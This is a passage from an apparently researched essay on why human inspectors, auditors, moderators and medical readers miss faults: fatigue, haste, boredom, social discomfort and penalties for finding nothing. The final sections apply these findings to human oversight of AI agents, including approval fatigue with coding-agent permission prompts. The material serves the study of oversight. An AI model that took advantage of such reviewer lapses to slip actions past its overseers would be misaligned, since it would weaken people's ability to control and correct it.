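For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 people who handle harmful content and behaviour for internet companies. They argue that emotion is part of these people's expertise, helping them sense whether something breaks a rule, judge how serious it is and imagine how a decision will affect the people involved. One interviewee's managers had worried that graphic content would be too upsetting for people with certain experiences. She told them that her own experiences helped her take it in because she could relate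 to it.

Emotion can also motivate reviewers to keep looking. Another interviewee sometimes wanted to stop, but a sense of duty kept her going because she thought many more people would see the material if she stopped. Her sense of duty resembles the pride in thoroughness in the second section's model.

These interviews are better evidence about motives than about performance. Most of the 47 interviewees had held managerial posts, nearly three-quarters had at least ten years' experience, and they had more choice over their work than moderators on a quota. People who could not stand the work had probably left long before. The researchers did not test whether those who felt more also detected more. Some distress may sharpen attention while a great deal overwhelms the reviewer, in which case an average across all moderators could show no effect.

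### The missing link between distress and misses

None of these surveys compares moderators' distress with the number of violations they missed. One of the few studies to test professional moderators' judgement, *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin et al., 2024), examined repetition instead. The 199 moderators in its experiment were more likely to believe false headlines they had seen before. This shows that review work can change a reviewer's judgement through repetition, even when the material is not upsetting.

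Employers that audit moderators' decisions already have accuracy scores, which they could in principle match with answers to a distress questionnaire. But moderators, especially the most distressed, may not answer candidly. At the entertainment company, 31% had at least some concern about the confidentiality of the wellbeing service, and people with such concerns were more distressed. African interviewees said that what they told company counsellors reached their managers.

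Work records offer a way around this. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that slower reactions and lower efficiency could be signs of stress. If so, distressed moderators would take longer on each item and miss their quotas, while moderators trying to escape the material would speed up. A researcher could check whether a moderator works faster and makes more mistakes than usual on the few items right after a very disturbing one.

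## What inspection records show about tired and hurried inspectors

Employers in several other fields keep detailed records of checking work. When a health inspector visits a restaurant, for example, the report shows who went, when the visit began and ended, and which violations the inspector found. Researchers have used such records to study how thoroughly people check at different points in a working day. The records cover thousands or even millions of real decisions but rarely include how the people doing the checking felt.

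### Restaurant inspections over a working day

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analyzes 12,017 food-safety inspections in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois and Camden County in New Jersey. Between 2007 and 2015, 86 inspectors visited 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses. On average, a visit took about an hour and inspectors recorded 2.4 violations. They usually made one to three visits a day, with travel and office work in between.

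The number of violations in a report depends on how well the restaurant follows the rules and on how hard the inspector looks. To separate the two, Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same restaurant at different points in the inspector's day, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between restaurants or between inspectors. They also adjusted for the time of day, the month and year, the type of inspection and how many times inspectors had visited the restaurant before. They assumed that inspectors sometimes miss violations but do not invent them, since a citation needs evidence, so they took a lower count to mean a less thorough inspection.

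Reported violations could also have declined over the day because inspectors visited the worst restaurants first. In an earlier draft, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel checked for this using each restaurant's previous report. Restaurants with more violations last time were inspected very slightly later in the day. Inspectors also said that kitchens often get dirtier as they serve more customers. Both patterns would tend to hide a decline in thoroughness.

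The main results below come from the *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*. A visit counts as likely to overrun if it would end after the inspector's usual finishing time, assuming it took as long as the restaurant's previous inspection.

| Circumstance | Violations cited | Length of visit | Violations cited per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra hour of inspecting earlier that day | 3.7% fewer | 3.1% shorter | 1.9% fewer |
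| Visit likely to overrun the usual finishing time | 5.0% fewer | 4.3% shorter | No clear change |
| Each extra violation at the previous restaurant | 1.7% more | Little change | 1.0% more |

These effects are small. At an average of 2.4 violations per visit, an inspector who has already worked an extra hour records about one fewer violation in every eleven visits.

### Tiredness or the wish to leave on time

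When a visit was likely to run past the end of the workday, inspectors cut it short but found violations at about the same rate while they were there. Ibanez and Toffel conclude that the inspectors did this to leave on time, not because they were tired, since tiredness would have lowered that rate. The drop in violations found was larger when the likely overrun was longer, reaching about 10% for overruns of more than an hour and a half. Employers may have contributed to the haste by discouraging overtime.

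This result is somewhat fragile. In the 2017 draft, it lost statistical significance when Ibanez and Toffel adjusted for each hour of the day instead of three broad periods. They attribute this to overlap between the two measures, because visits that might overrun tend to start late in the day. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the data cannot fully separate the effect of a late hour from that of an approaching finishing time.

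After more hours of inspecting, inspectors shortened their visits and found fewer violations per hour. This fits tiredness better than haste, but it would also fit boredom. Longer gaps between inspections on the same day made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that inspectors needed rest, although they may have spent the gaps driving or answering emails. Their notes on each violation did not get shorter as the day went on, so if they were saving effort, they seem to have saved it on looking for violations rather than on paperwork.

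Hurried inspectors may have skipped the less important checks. Visits likely to overrun produced 6.3% fewer citations for lesser violations, such as improper use of gloves, but no clear drop in citations for critical violations, which contribute more directly to illness. This would be an example of the possibility raised in the first section, that people who inspect less may leave out the steps that matter least, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an equal effect on both kinds. Inspectors also seemed to cite fewer violations of both kinds the more hours they had already worked, though the evidence for critical violations was weak.

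The effect of the previous restaurant is harder to explain by tiredness or haste. Inspectors cited about 8% more violations after visiting a restaurant that had clearly worsened since its last inspection, while a clear improvement had no detectable effect. The number of violations at one restaurant still affected the count two visits later, and the effect persisted after a night's sleep. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad restaurant puts inspectors in a sterner mood or leads them to expect more violations. The second explanation resembles a result from the search experiments described earlier, in which a burst of common targets made people more willing to report rare ones.

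Inspectors were stricter at the next restaurant after a visit with many citations, which is also mild evidence against one form of aversion. Citing a violation can start an argument with the restaurant's staff, who may threaten to appeal or sue. If such arguments discouraged inspectors from citing violations, we would expect them to be more lenient at the next restaurant.

### How many violations go unreported

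In the 2017 draft, Ibanez and Toffel estimated that inspectors across the United States would cite about 109,000 more violations a year if they weren't affected by the hours they had already worked or the risk of finishing late. That is about 4.5% of the 2.4 million violations Ibanez and Toffel assumed inspectors cite each year. They also assumed that inspectors visit each of the country's roughly one million food businesses once a year, and that the three places in the data are typical.

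The supplement to the final paper gives a range from about 25,000 to 267,000. This range combines weaker schedule effects with greater alertness after a bad restaurant, so it does not measure what tired inspectors miss. The top figure assumes that employers could remove the schedule effects completely and double whatever causes the extra alertness.

The health benefits are much less certain. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported that Americans could avoid 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospitalisations. Estimates this large depend on earlier research in Los Angeles, where a 5% improvement in restaurants' hygiene scores coincided with a 20% fall in hospitalisations for foodborne illness. Applying that ratio to the supplement's most optimistic case, an 11% increase in citations, gives a 44% fall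 in hospitalisations. Ibanez and Toffel acknowledge that the additional violations might be less dangerous than those inspectors already find.

Familiarity may matter more than the schedule. In Ibanez and Toffel's data, inspectors who had visited a restaurant before cited about 11% fewer violations than those who had not. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found a larger gap in Florida, where inspectors new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations before adjustment for other differences. A returning inspector may be bored with the restaurant, friendly with the owner or convinced that nothing has changed. Inspectors can also have financial reasons to report less, as pollution auditors in Gujarat did when the factories they audited paid them.

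### Hand-washing and the end of a hospital shift

Hospital staff also follow safety rules less often as a shift goes on. Dai, Milkman and Hofmann (2015), in *The impact of time at work and time off from work*, found that staff cleaned their hands about 43% of the times they should have in the first hour of work, and 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift. Relias Media's *Hand-Washing Compliance Declines at the End of Hospital Workers’ Shift* reports a sample of 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals over three years. According to ISHN's *Hospital workers wash hands less frequently toward end of shift, study finds*, sensors on the soap and sanitiser dispensers read the workers' badges, so the figures do not rely on self-reports.

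The fall was steeper when the work was more intense. Dai and colleagues also report that people washed their hands more after a longer break between shifts, especially if they had ended the previous shift with a low rate. This points to tiredness more than to a wish to go home, since time off would not make anyone less eager to leave at the end of the next shift. The researchers attribute the fall to depleted self-control, an idea that did badly in the large replications described earlier. Tired staff could also be saving their effort for their main duties, such as giving patients the right medicine, without any general loss of self-control.

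Aversion could contribute too. Repeated washing can make hands sore, so the task may become more unpleasant over a shift, and a few days off would give the skin time to recover. The sensor data don't show whether a nurse has painful hands or is exhausted.

Tiredness also accounts for only part of the missed hand-washing. Even in the first hour of a shift, hospital staff missed 57% of the occasions when they should have washed, so most of the lapses would remain if staff stayed that fresh until the end.

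Emergency doctors provide clearer evidence of planning around the end of a shift. The economist David Chan found that as the end approached, doctors accepted fewer patients and spent less time on those they did accept, and their care cost more. He also studied how this behaviour changed with the overlap between one doctor's shift and the next. A longer overlap makes it easier to leave new patients to a colleague without changing how long the first doctor has been working, so the comparison helps separate planning from tiredness. Chan describes the behaviour as strategic. He concludes that the amount of "slacking off" was close to the best a hospital could achieve once it counted the value of the doctors' time, so an employer should not assume that all such behaviour is harmful.

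### Patent examiners with less time

A shortage of time can make inspectors check less, even when they aren't tired or eager to leave. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed US patent examiners through promotions that each reduced their hours per application. An examiner of artificial intelligence patents had about 45 hours per application at a junior grade and 23 at a senior one. Examiners must grant a patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it, so an examiner who runs out of time to find those reasons will tend to grant it.

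The data covered about 1.4 million applications and 9,000 examiners. As examiners rose from the junior to the senior grade and their time per application fell by about half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner with the same person at other grades, so the share did not rise only because of who gets promoted. Owners were also less likely to pay to renew patents that senior examiners had granted, which suggests that some of the additional patents had little value.

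Promotion can also bring less supervision, which would make it easier to neglect the work. Frakes and Wasserman think lack of time is the better explanation, partly because grant rates rose even after promotions that gave examiners no new authority to sign off decisions. They also note that examiners cut back most on refusals for obviousness, which take the longest to prepare. This second argument is weak, because an examiner who disliked effort would also cut the most laborious work first.

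The pattern between promotions is a better reason to doubt that boredom caused the rise. Grant rates jumped when an examiner reached a new grade and then tended to fall over the following years. After nine years at the senior grade, examiners' grant rates were about 7 percentage points lower than when they first reached it. If they had been growing bored, their scrutiny should have declined over time, but it seems to have recovered as they learned to work within the shorter time allotted.

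### Judges and the order of cases

In the best-known study of tired decision-makers, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) examined the rulings of eight judges at parole hearings in Israel. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero over each session, then returned to about 65% after a meal break. The researchers argued that repeated decisions wore the judges out and led them to choose the easier option of refusing.

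This conclusion assumes that the prisoners heard just before a break had cases as good as those heard just after it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year that the cases heard before a break were weaker. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Such prisoners win parole less often, so favourable rulings would have become rarer late in a session even if the judges had not tired. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained after they adjusted for legal representation.

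Glöckner (2016) suggested that the order could also matter if judges avoided starting a long case just before lunch. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so these judges would have left the more promising prisoners until afterwards. His simulations showed that this could produce much of the apparent effect. The judges would then have been planning around their break, much as Chan's emergency doctors planned around the end of a shift, and would not have judged any individual case differently.

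The original result is therefore poor evidence that fatigue changes decisions. Even if it were sound, it would be little help in understanding missed errors, because nobody knows which rulings were right. Ibanez and Toffel also point out that the easy choice differs between the two jobs, since a tired judge can simply refuse but an inspector has to work harder to be strict.

### Mammogram readers who speed up

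Researchers can avoid the problem of case order by setting the order themselves. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues did this in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (2016), a trial at 46 English breast-screening centres with mammograms from 1,194,147 women. Two trained readers examine each woman's images. If both go through a batch in the same order and their attention fades, both will be least attentive for the same women. The researchers therefore had one reader work in reverse order in a randomly chosen half of the batches.

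Having the two readers view the mammograms in different orders made no detectable difference. The centres found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders differed and 0.87% when they were the same. The readers also did not disagree more often when the orders differed, although they should have if one was alert while the other was tiring. However, a typical batch contained only 35 women's mammograms, which may be too few for attention to fade much.

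Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the trial's data to study longer stretches of work. They joined batches that a reader had examined with no break of 20 minutes or more between them, and followed performance over as many as 200 women. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. The share of cancers detected did not change significantly.

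These readers spent a quarter less time searching without clearly missing more, which is evidence against a simple rule that less inspection means more errors. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that experts take in a lot at first glance, so a shorter search loses them little. The readers also chose their own pace and breaks. The screening programme regularly reviews cancers that readers may have missed, which gives the readers a strong reason to care about the result.

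The finding does not rule out a modest decline in detection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, the central estimate amounts to a fall of about 8% in the odds, and the interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%. Cancers are so rare that a loss of this size could go unnoticed even in data on more than a million women.

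A Norwegian study they describe, of 148 radiologists and 610,104 women, did find that detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. The English estimate implies a fall in detected cancers of about 4% over the same number of cases, so the two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. In both countries, readers seem to have become less willing to raise an alarm as they went on (a higher criterion, in the terms of the first section). Tiredness could explain this change, but so could getting used to a long run of healthy women.

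Very long shifts seem to be worse. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of 10 trainee radiologists who worked shifts of more than 10 hours. Their first report differed seriously from the final one in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier. A study of 2.9 million examinations also found that serious discrepancies were more common late in shifts and when the workload was high. These results are compatible with the mammogram findings, since reading 200 mammograms takes only a few hours. They do not separate the effect of tiredness from that of pressure to clear the remaining cases.

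### Covert tests at airports

Covert tests measure misses directly, because the tester knows what was in the bag. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a 2017 CBS News report that screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives in one undercover operation at US airports. This figure doesn't identify a cause, because it doesn't show how long each screener had been working or whether they looked carefully at the image. Screeners also almost never encounter a real bomb, so the prevalence effect could explain many of the misses even among people who were rested and willing.

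An experiment on tiredness split 22 screeners at an international airport into two groups. One worked for 20 minutes at a time, as usual, while the other could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked. Both groups detected a similar share of the fake threats that the researchers had added to the images. Performance declined over time when bags came through quickly, but there was little sign of a decline at a slower pace. Screeners who chose when to stop also said they felt more engaged. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups, but it doesn't support the idea that 20 minutes is a natural limit.

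### Looking for dislike in the records

None of these studies shows that people checked less because they disliked the task. Parts of an inspector's job are unpleasant, such as examining the shelves of a walk-in freezer or arguing with an angry manager, but the reports do not record which visits involved such work. The hospital and patent records do not identify unpleasant tasks either.

The usual comparisons cannot fully separate tiredness, haste and dislike of the work. As the day goes on, inspectors grow more tired, get closer to going home and have repeated the task more often, and each of these can lead to shorter checks and fewer findings. As in Mackworth's experiments, the effect of breaks doesn't show whether tiredness or boredom was responsible, because rest relieves both. Comparing visits that might run late with visits that wouldn't helps to identify haste, but inspectors who dislike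 the work have more reason to want to leave on time.

Ibanez and Toffel's method could come closer to the first section's test of aversion if the records listed every item on the checklist. A researcher could then see whether inspectors started skipping the freezer before they started skipping equally slow checks in the warm dining room. If this happened early in the day, with plenty of time left, tiredness and haste would be unlikely explanations.

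An organisation that reviews AI transcripts could run this test more easily than a health department, because its software controls the queue. It could give reviewers distressing and neutral transcripts in random order and record how much of each they opened. It would need to plant violations that were equally hard to find in both kinds. Otherwise, reviewers might spend less time on the distressing transcripts because the violations in them were more obvious.

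## How financial auditors come to skip steps and avoid awkward questions

Surveys let researchers ask people directly what they skipped, which inspection records do not. Since the 1970s, researchers have anonymously surveyed financial auditors about whether they have ever signed for work they did not do. Researchers have also run experiments on two unpleasant parts of an auditor's job: asking a senior person for more evidence, and facing a supervisor after an expensive inquiry has found nothing.

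### What an auditor signs for

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. They work from an audit programme, a list of required steps. One step might be to write to 40 customers and ask whether they owe the amounts shown in the company's books. A junior auditor sends the letters, compares the replies with the books, records the results in a working paper and initials the step in the programme. A manager then reviews the papers, and the partner in charge decides whether the firm can vouch for the accounts.

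A junior who writes to only 15 of the 40 customers but initials the step anyway has signed off prematurely. The partner does not normally repeat the work, so they have to rely on the initials. In the 1970s, the American accountants' professional body set up the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities to inquire into auditing. Its *Report, Conclusions, and Recommendations* (1978) called premature sign-off the most serious failing revealed by its survey of auditors, because a partner with false information about the work cannot make an informed decision.

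Auditors can sometimes leave out a step legitimately, because they judge it unnecessary and say so in the working paper, or because another step may cover the same risk. But premature sign-off records the skipped step as done, which hides the omission from everyone who relies on the file.

### What auditors admit

John Grant Rhode of the University of California, Berkeley, ran the Commission's survey in 1976. He received answers from 1,526 American accountants, about a quarter of whom had left auditing. He asked whether they had ever signed off a required step that no other step covered "without completing the work or noting the omission of procedures". Of those still in practice, 58% said yes, as did 60% of those who had left. About 80% of those who admitted it said they had done it fewer than ten times and were satisfied with how much they had examined.

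Most later surveys were much smaller. Alderman and Deitrick's 1982 survey covered 274 American auditors, and Kelley and Margheim's 1990 survey covered 88, matching junior staff with seniors. McNair surveyed junior accountants in 1991, and *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (Raghunathan, 1991) surveyed auditors at the eight largest firms. *A Comparative Examination of Auditor Premature Sign-Offs* (Reckers, Wheeler and Wong-On-Wing, 1997) used a method that makes it safer to confess. *Underreporting of Audit Time and Premature Sign-Off in Western Europe* (Arnold, Bernardi and colleagues, 2002) lists 22 earlier articles on premature sign-off and on hiding hours worked.

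| Survey | Who answered | Period covered | Share admitting premature sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode | 1,126 practising auditors | Career so far | 58% |
| McNair | 150 junior staff | Career so far | 21% |
| Raghunathan | 409 auditors of all ranks | Career so far | 58% |
| Reckers and colleagues | Some of 119 senior auditors | Past year | 78% |

McNair's figure may be so low because of the other options in the survey, which listed ten ways of coping with a tight budget. People admitted the milder ones more often. Sixty per cent had accepted a weak explanation from a client, 43% had failed to pursue a questionable item, and 35% had done a superficial review. An auditor who had glanced at a document might have called that a superficial review in McNair's survey and a premature sign-off in Rhode's. Firms counselled auditors for accepting weak explanations but could dismiss them for signing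 off early, so auditors also had more reason to conceal early sign-offs.

### Why anonymous answers can be too low or too high

To find out how much auditors conceal, Reckers and colleagues asked some of them directly and others through a randomised response technique. In a typical version, each person privately tosses a coin to decide whether to answer the sensitive question or a harmless one. The researcher cannot tell which question anyone answered, but can still estimate the overall rate. Suppose that 20% of people would say yes to the harmless question, and that 49% of all the answers are yes. The share saying yes to the sensitive question is then

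(0.49 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.78

With this kind of protection, auditors reported signing off prematurely almost ten times a year on average, significantly more than those who had to answer directly. But the coin toss makes the estimate less precise. In the invented example with 60 people, the margin of error would be about 25 percentage points either way, so the real figure of 78%, which comes from a small survey, is probably rough too.

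Surveys can also overstate how often auditors skip steps. Fewer than a third of the 4,888 accountants Rhode contacted completed the questionnaire, and those with a grievance against their firm may have been more likely to respond. Some may have reported skipping steps that weren't strictly required. A question about what someone has "ever" done also counts one lapse in a twenty-year career the same as a weekly habit. Raghunathan concluded that premature sign-offs were not uncommon but did not seem frequent.

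Former auditors answering Rhode's question admitted premature sign-off at nearly the same rate as current auditors, although they had less to fear from admitting it. This suggests that fear for their jobs did not greatly distort current auditors' answers, unless current auditors had in fact signed off prematurely more often and underreported it.

### Tight budgets, boring work and steps that seem pointless

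Audit firms set a time budget for each part of an audit, and auditors who overrun it may damage their prospects of promotion. Rhode asked what mainly motivated people to sign off steps they had not done. Of the 1,526 respondents, 633 gave the most common answer, time-budget pressure. Another 364 said people considered the step immaterial or unnecessary, and 202 said people did not understand it. Only 114, or 7%, gave answers the survey classed as laziness or boredom with tedious work.

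Boredom looks more important in a British survey of newly qualified accountants, Willett and Page's *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996). According to Arnold and colleagues, 61% gave budget pressure as a reason for considering irregular methods, 41% gave unimportant work and 30% gave boring work. These figures total more than 100%, so people could evidently give several reasons, whereas Rhode had asked for the main one. Boredom may therefore often contribute to a shortcut without being its main cause. A bored auditor also has a motive to decide that a step is unimportant, much as a bored overseer has a motive to believe that the machine is reliable.

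Time budgets seem to matter most when auditors think that nobody could meet them. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, studied audit seniors in Ireland and found that poor practices became much more common as budgets became nearly impossible to meet. A survey cannot rule out that auditors who cut corners call their budgets impossible as an excuse. Nehme, Michael and Haslam (2022), in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour*, asked staff at Britain's four largest firms about budgets and deadlines, and also treated premature sign-off as a sign of poor auditing.

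Time budgets seem to matter less in experiments. Arnold and colleagues gave 200 partners and managers in seven Western European countries a case about an auditor who was running over budget. A history of budget trouble made the auditor more likely to hide hours, but not more likely to sign off on unfinished steps. In another experiment, accountants hid more hours when budgets were tighter, but premature sign-off did not change. An earlier experiment by Bernardi and Arnold, however, found that a history of budget trouble increased both. These results suggest that many auditors who run short of time would rather work unpaid than leave a step undone.

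More than half of Rhode's respondents said they reacted to time pressure by finishing required work in their own time without reporting it. This protects the current audit but misleads the firm about how long the work takes. Because the budget appears sufficient, the firm may set the same one next year, or a tighter one, for someone less willing to work unpaid.

Some premature sign-offs come from instructions rather than the auditor's own reluctance. More than 10% of Rhode's respondents said that senior staff had told them to sign off a step without completing the work. When asked what happened after an omission was discovered, respondents described dismissals and reprimands, but in 152 answers they said that the firm had accepted the reason for the omission and done nothing. Willett and Page likewise found more shortcuts where accountants thought their firm's culture accepted them.

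### Avoiding an awkward meeting

Much of an auditor's evidence comes from the client's managers. A junior auditor who notices that an explanation does not add up may have to go back to a finance director for more documents. The work itself may be easy, but *Research Insights*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), describes these meetings as potentially awkward or intimidating for staff with only one or two years' experience.

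Bennett and Hatfield (2013), in *The Effect of the Social Mismatch between Staff Auditors and Client Management*, examined this discomfort with a survey and an experiment. The survey showed that junior auditors often deal with managers who are older, more experienced and more knowledgeable about accounting. In the experiment, participants who faced such a manager asked for less evidence because they wanted to avoid the meeting. They were less reluctant when they could ask by email.

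This experiment comes closer than most of the evidence so far to the test of aversion described in the first section, because it varied how uncomfortable asking was and measured how much evidence people gathered. A junior might also trust an experienced manager more and see less need to check, but trust alone would not explain why email helped, since the manager is just as experienced by email. Email also saves effort and gives people time to choose their words, so the improvement may not be due only to avoiding embarrassment.

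About half of the participants who did not collect all the evidence also documented their findings vaguely or inappropriately, which Bennett and Hatfield thought would make a reviewer less likely to notice the gaps. A vague note is less dishonest than a false signature but can have much the same effect. Some of these participants may have been covering up, while others may not have known how to describe what they had left out.

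In *Pengaruh Auditor-Client Social Mismatch dan Tipe Supervisor terhadap Kualitas Audit*, Cahyonowati and Darsono ran a related experiment with accounting students in Indonesia and also found that a social mismatch with the client harmed audit quality. Students have little practice dealing with managers, so they may find meeting them harder than working auditors do.

Asking questions by email spares auditors some discomfort but may also deprive them of useful information. A manager who would hesitate if asked in person can take an hour to write a polished reply. Bennett later began researching what auditors lose when they cannot see the other person, according to the Isenberg School of Management, where he worked.

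Social discomfort is different from pressure to please a paying client. In Rhode's survey, only 4% of respondents said they had ever failed to adjust a client's accounts because the change would harm the client's finances. Auditors may therefore insist on correcting the problems they find and still avoid the conversations that would reveal others.

### Blamed for finding nothing

Auditors are supposed to investigate anything suspicious, such as sales that rise while the number of customers falls. Most suspicious signs have innocent explanations, so the auditor usually spends time on an inquiry that finds no error or fraud in the accounts.

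*The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016) tested how supervisors rate a junior auditor who investigates a possible misstatement. The junior auditor's judgement and actions stayed the same, and only the result of the inquiry varied. Supervisors gave lower ratings when the inquiry found no misstatement, even though the decision to investigate had been just as reasonable. Psychologists call this the outcome effect. Auditors in the field also expected their superiors to judge them this way, which could discourage them from starting an inquiry.

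A simple calculation shows how strong this discouragement could be. Suppose that a successful inquiry raises an auditor's rating by 3 points and a fruitless one lowers it by 1. With p as the chance of finding a misstatement, an auditor who cares only about the rating gains from investigating if

3p − (1 − p) > 0

which requires p to be more than 25%. If only one suspicious sign in twenty reflects a real misstatement, the auditor does better to ignore it. The figures are invented, but any penalty for finding nothing creates a threshold of this kind, and it can be far too high when the misstatement would be very costly.

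Juniors who consulted their supervisors during the inquiry received better ratings, but those who found nothing were still rated lower than those who found something. According to IFAC, this penalty persisted even when the supervisor had approved the extra work. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the same penalty in a replication, also titled *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, and tried and failed to remove it.

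In three experiments reported in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2021) found that rewarding auditors for reasonable but fruitless inquiries can backfire. Rewarded auditors became less sensitive to warning signs in later tasks and less willing to report serious ones to their managers. The researchers' explanation is that the auditors saw the unexpected reward as a lucky gain and became cautious about losing it, so they avoided the next inquiry, which they still regarded as a gamble.

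Consistent rewards worked better. In the third experiment, half of the 71 accounting students learned that their supervisor always supported reasonable inquiries, even fruitless ones. These students were more inclined to identify and pursue warning signs. This fits the explanation, because a predictable reward makes an inquiry less risky. But the participants were students responding to a description of a supervisor, and a real audit team might take years to believe that its manager had changed.

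The outcome effect is a form of aversion to the consequences of a review. An auditor might enjoy following up a suspicious figure but leave it alone for fear of a poor appraisal.

### What inspectors find in audit files

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits of listed companies. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, meaning the audit firm signed its opinion without enough suitable evidence. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the latest rates, from inspections of 780 audits at 143 firms.

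| Firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Four largest US firms | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside them | 76% | 58% |

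Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports separately, did worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

These rates do not describe the average audit. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors choose most audits for their apparent risk, examine only parts of each, and change their focus from year to year. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random. All three audits with deficiencies were among the 48.

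A deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong either. Inspectors often cannot tell, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public statements, and cannot question the company's managers or examine its books. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, adds that the findings concern compliance with professional standards and are not meant to assess an audit firm comprehensively.

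The rates are an even weaker measure of effort. In one of the Deloitte audits, the firm tested no controls over the accuracy of the prices that the client used to record some of its revenue, and took too small a sample in another test. The auditors may have been saving time or may have misjudged what the standards required. Inspectors could also miss premature sign-off. They may criticize a working paper that accurately records only 15 letters to customers, but think one that falsely records 40 is complete.

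The sharp improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, argues in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the fall at the four largest firms is too big to be chance and too sudden to be entirely due to better auditing. He suspects that the regulator has become more lenient after political pressure, budget cuts and the replacement of most of its board, although he admits that this is speculation. Any measure of AI oversight that relies on a second group of reviewers would have the same problem, because a falling error rate may mean that the first group is working better or that the second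 is checking less carefully.

### What carries over to the review of AI

An AI overseer's approval has the same weakness as an auditor's initials, because others rely on it without seeing the work. It is weaker in one respect, since an auditor normally has to write a working paper describing what they examined, while a person approving an agent's request may only have to click. Requiring a written reason would give a supervisor something to check, but Bennett and Hatfield's participants showed how easily a vague note can hide a gap in the work.

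AI oversight mostly lacks the client relationship found in financial auditing. Auditors work for investors, but the companies they audit pay them, a conflict that one former auditor describes in Insight Magazine as "a really difficult dynamic to navigate". Some regulators have tried to reduce this conflict by assigning auditors independently. An AI agent does not pay or outrank its overseer, and asking it for more evidence should cause little embarrassment. An overseer might question an agent more freely than a junior auditor questions a finance director.

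But the awkward conversation may be with a colleague. A reviewer who finds a gap in an agent's trace might have to ask a senior engineer for the missing records, or tell a product manager that a launch must wait. Bennett and Hatfield's result suggests that some reviewers would ignore the gap, particularly if they had to ask in person. An employer could test this by giving reviewers identical incomplete traces and having some request the missing part through a form and others ask a senior colleague for it.

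The outcome effect could become stronger as AI systems improve. An overseer who stops an agent for an hour and finds nothing wrong has delayed the work, and the more reliable the agent is, the more often a stop will find nothing. In the calculation above, the overseer investigates only if the chance of a real fault is above 25%, and with a very reliable agent even a suspicious action may fall below that. In the second section's models, a reviewer who found nothing lost only the effort of looking. If managers also rate that reviewer lower, an employer would need to offer a larger reward to get the same amount of checking.

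## What happens when people supervise AI at work

Coding agents leave a long record of human oversight because they need permission so often. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, required its user's approval by default before running most commands or changing a file. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these permission requests and warned of approval fatigue. The figure had reached 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

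### What an approval rate can show

A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and someone who never read them would approve 100%, a difference too small to tell the two apart. Users also reject harmless requests, for example because they have thought of a better way to do the task, and the 3% they rejected may include many of these.

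Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. For comparison, it reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they do object to some of what the agent proposes. But a plan contains more choices than a single command, so even a fully attentive user would probably reject more plans than commands.

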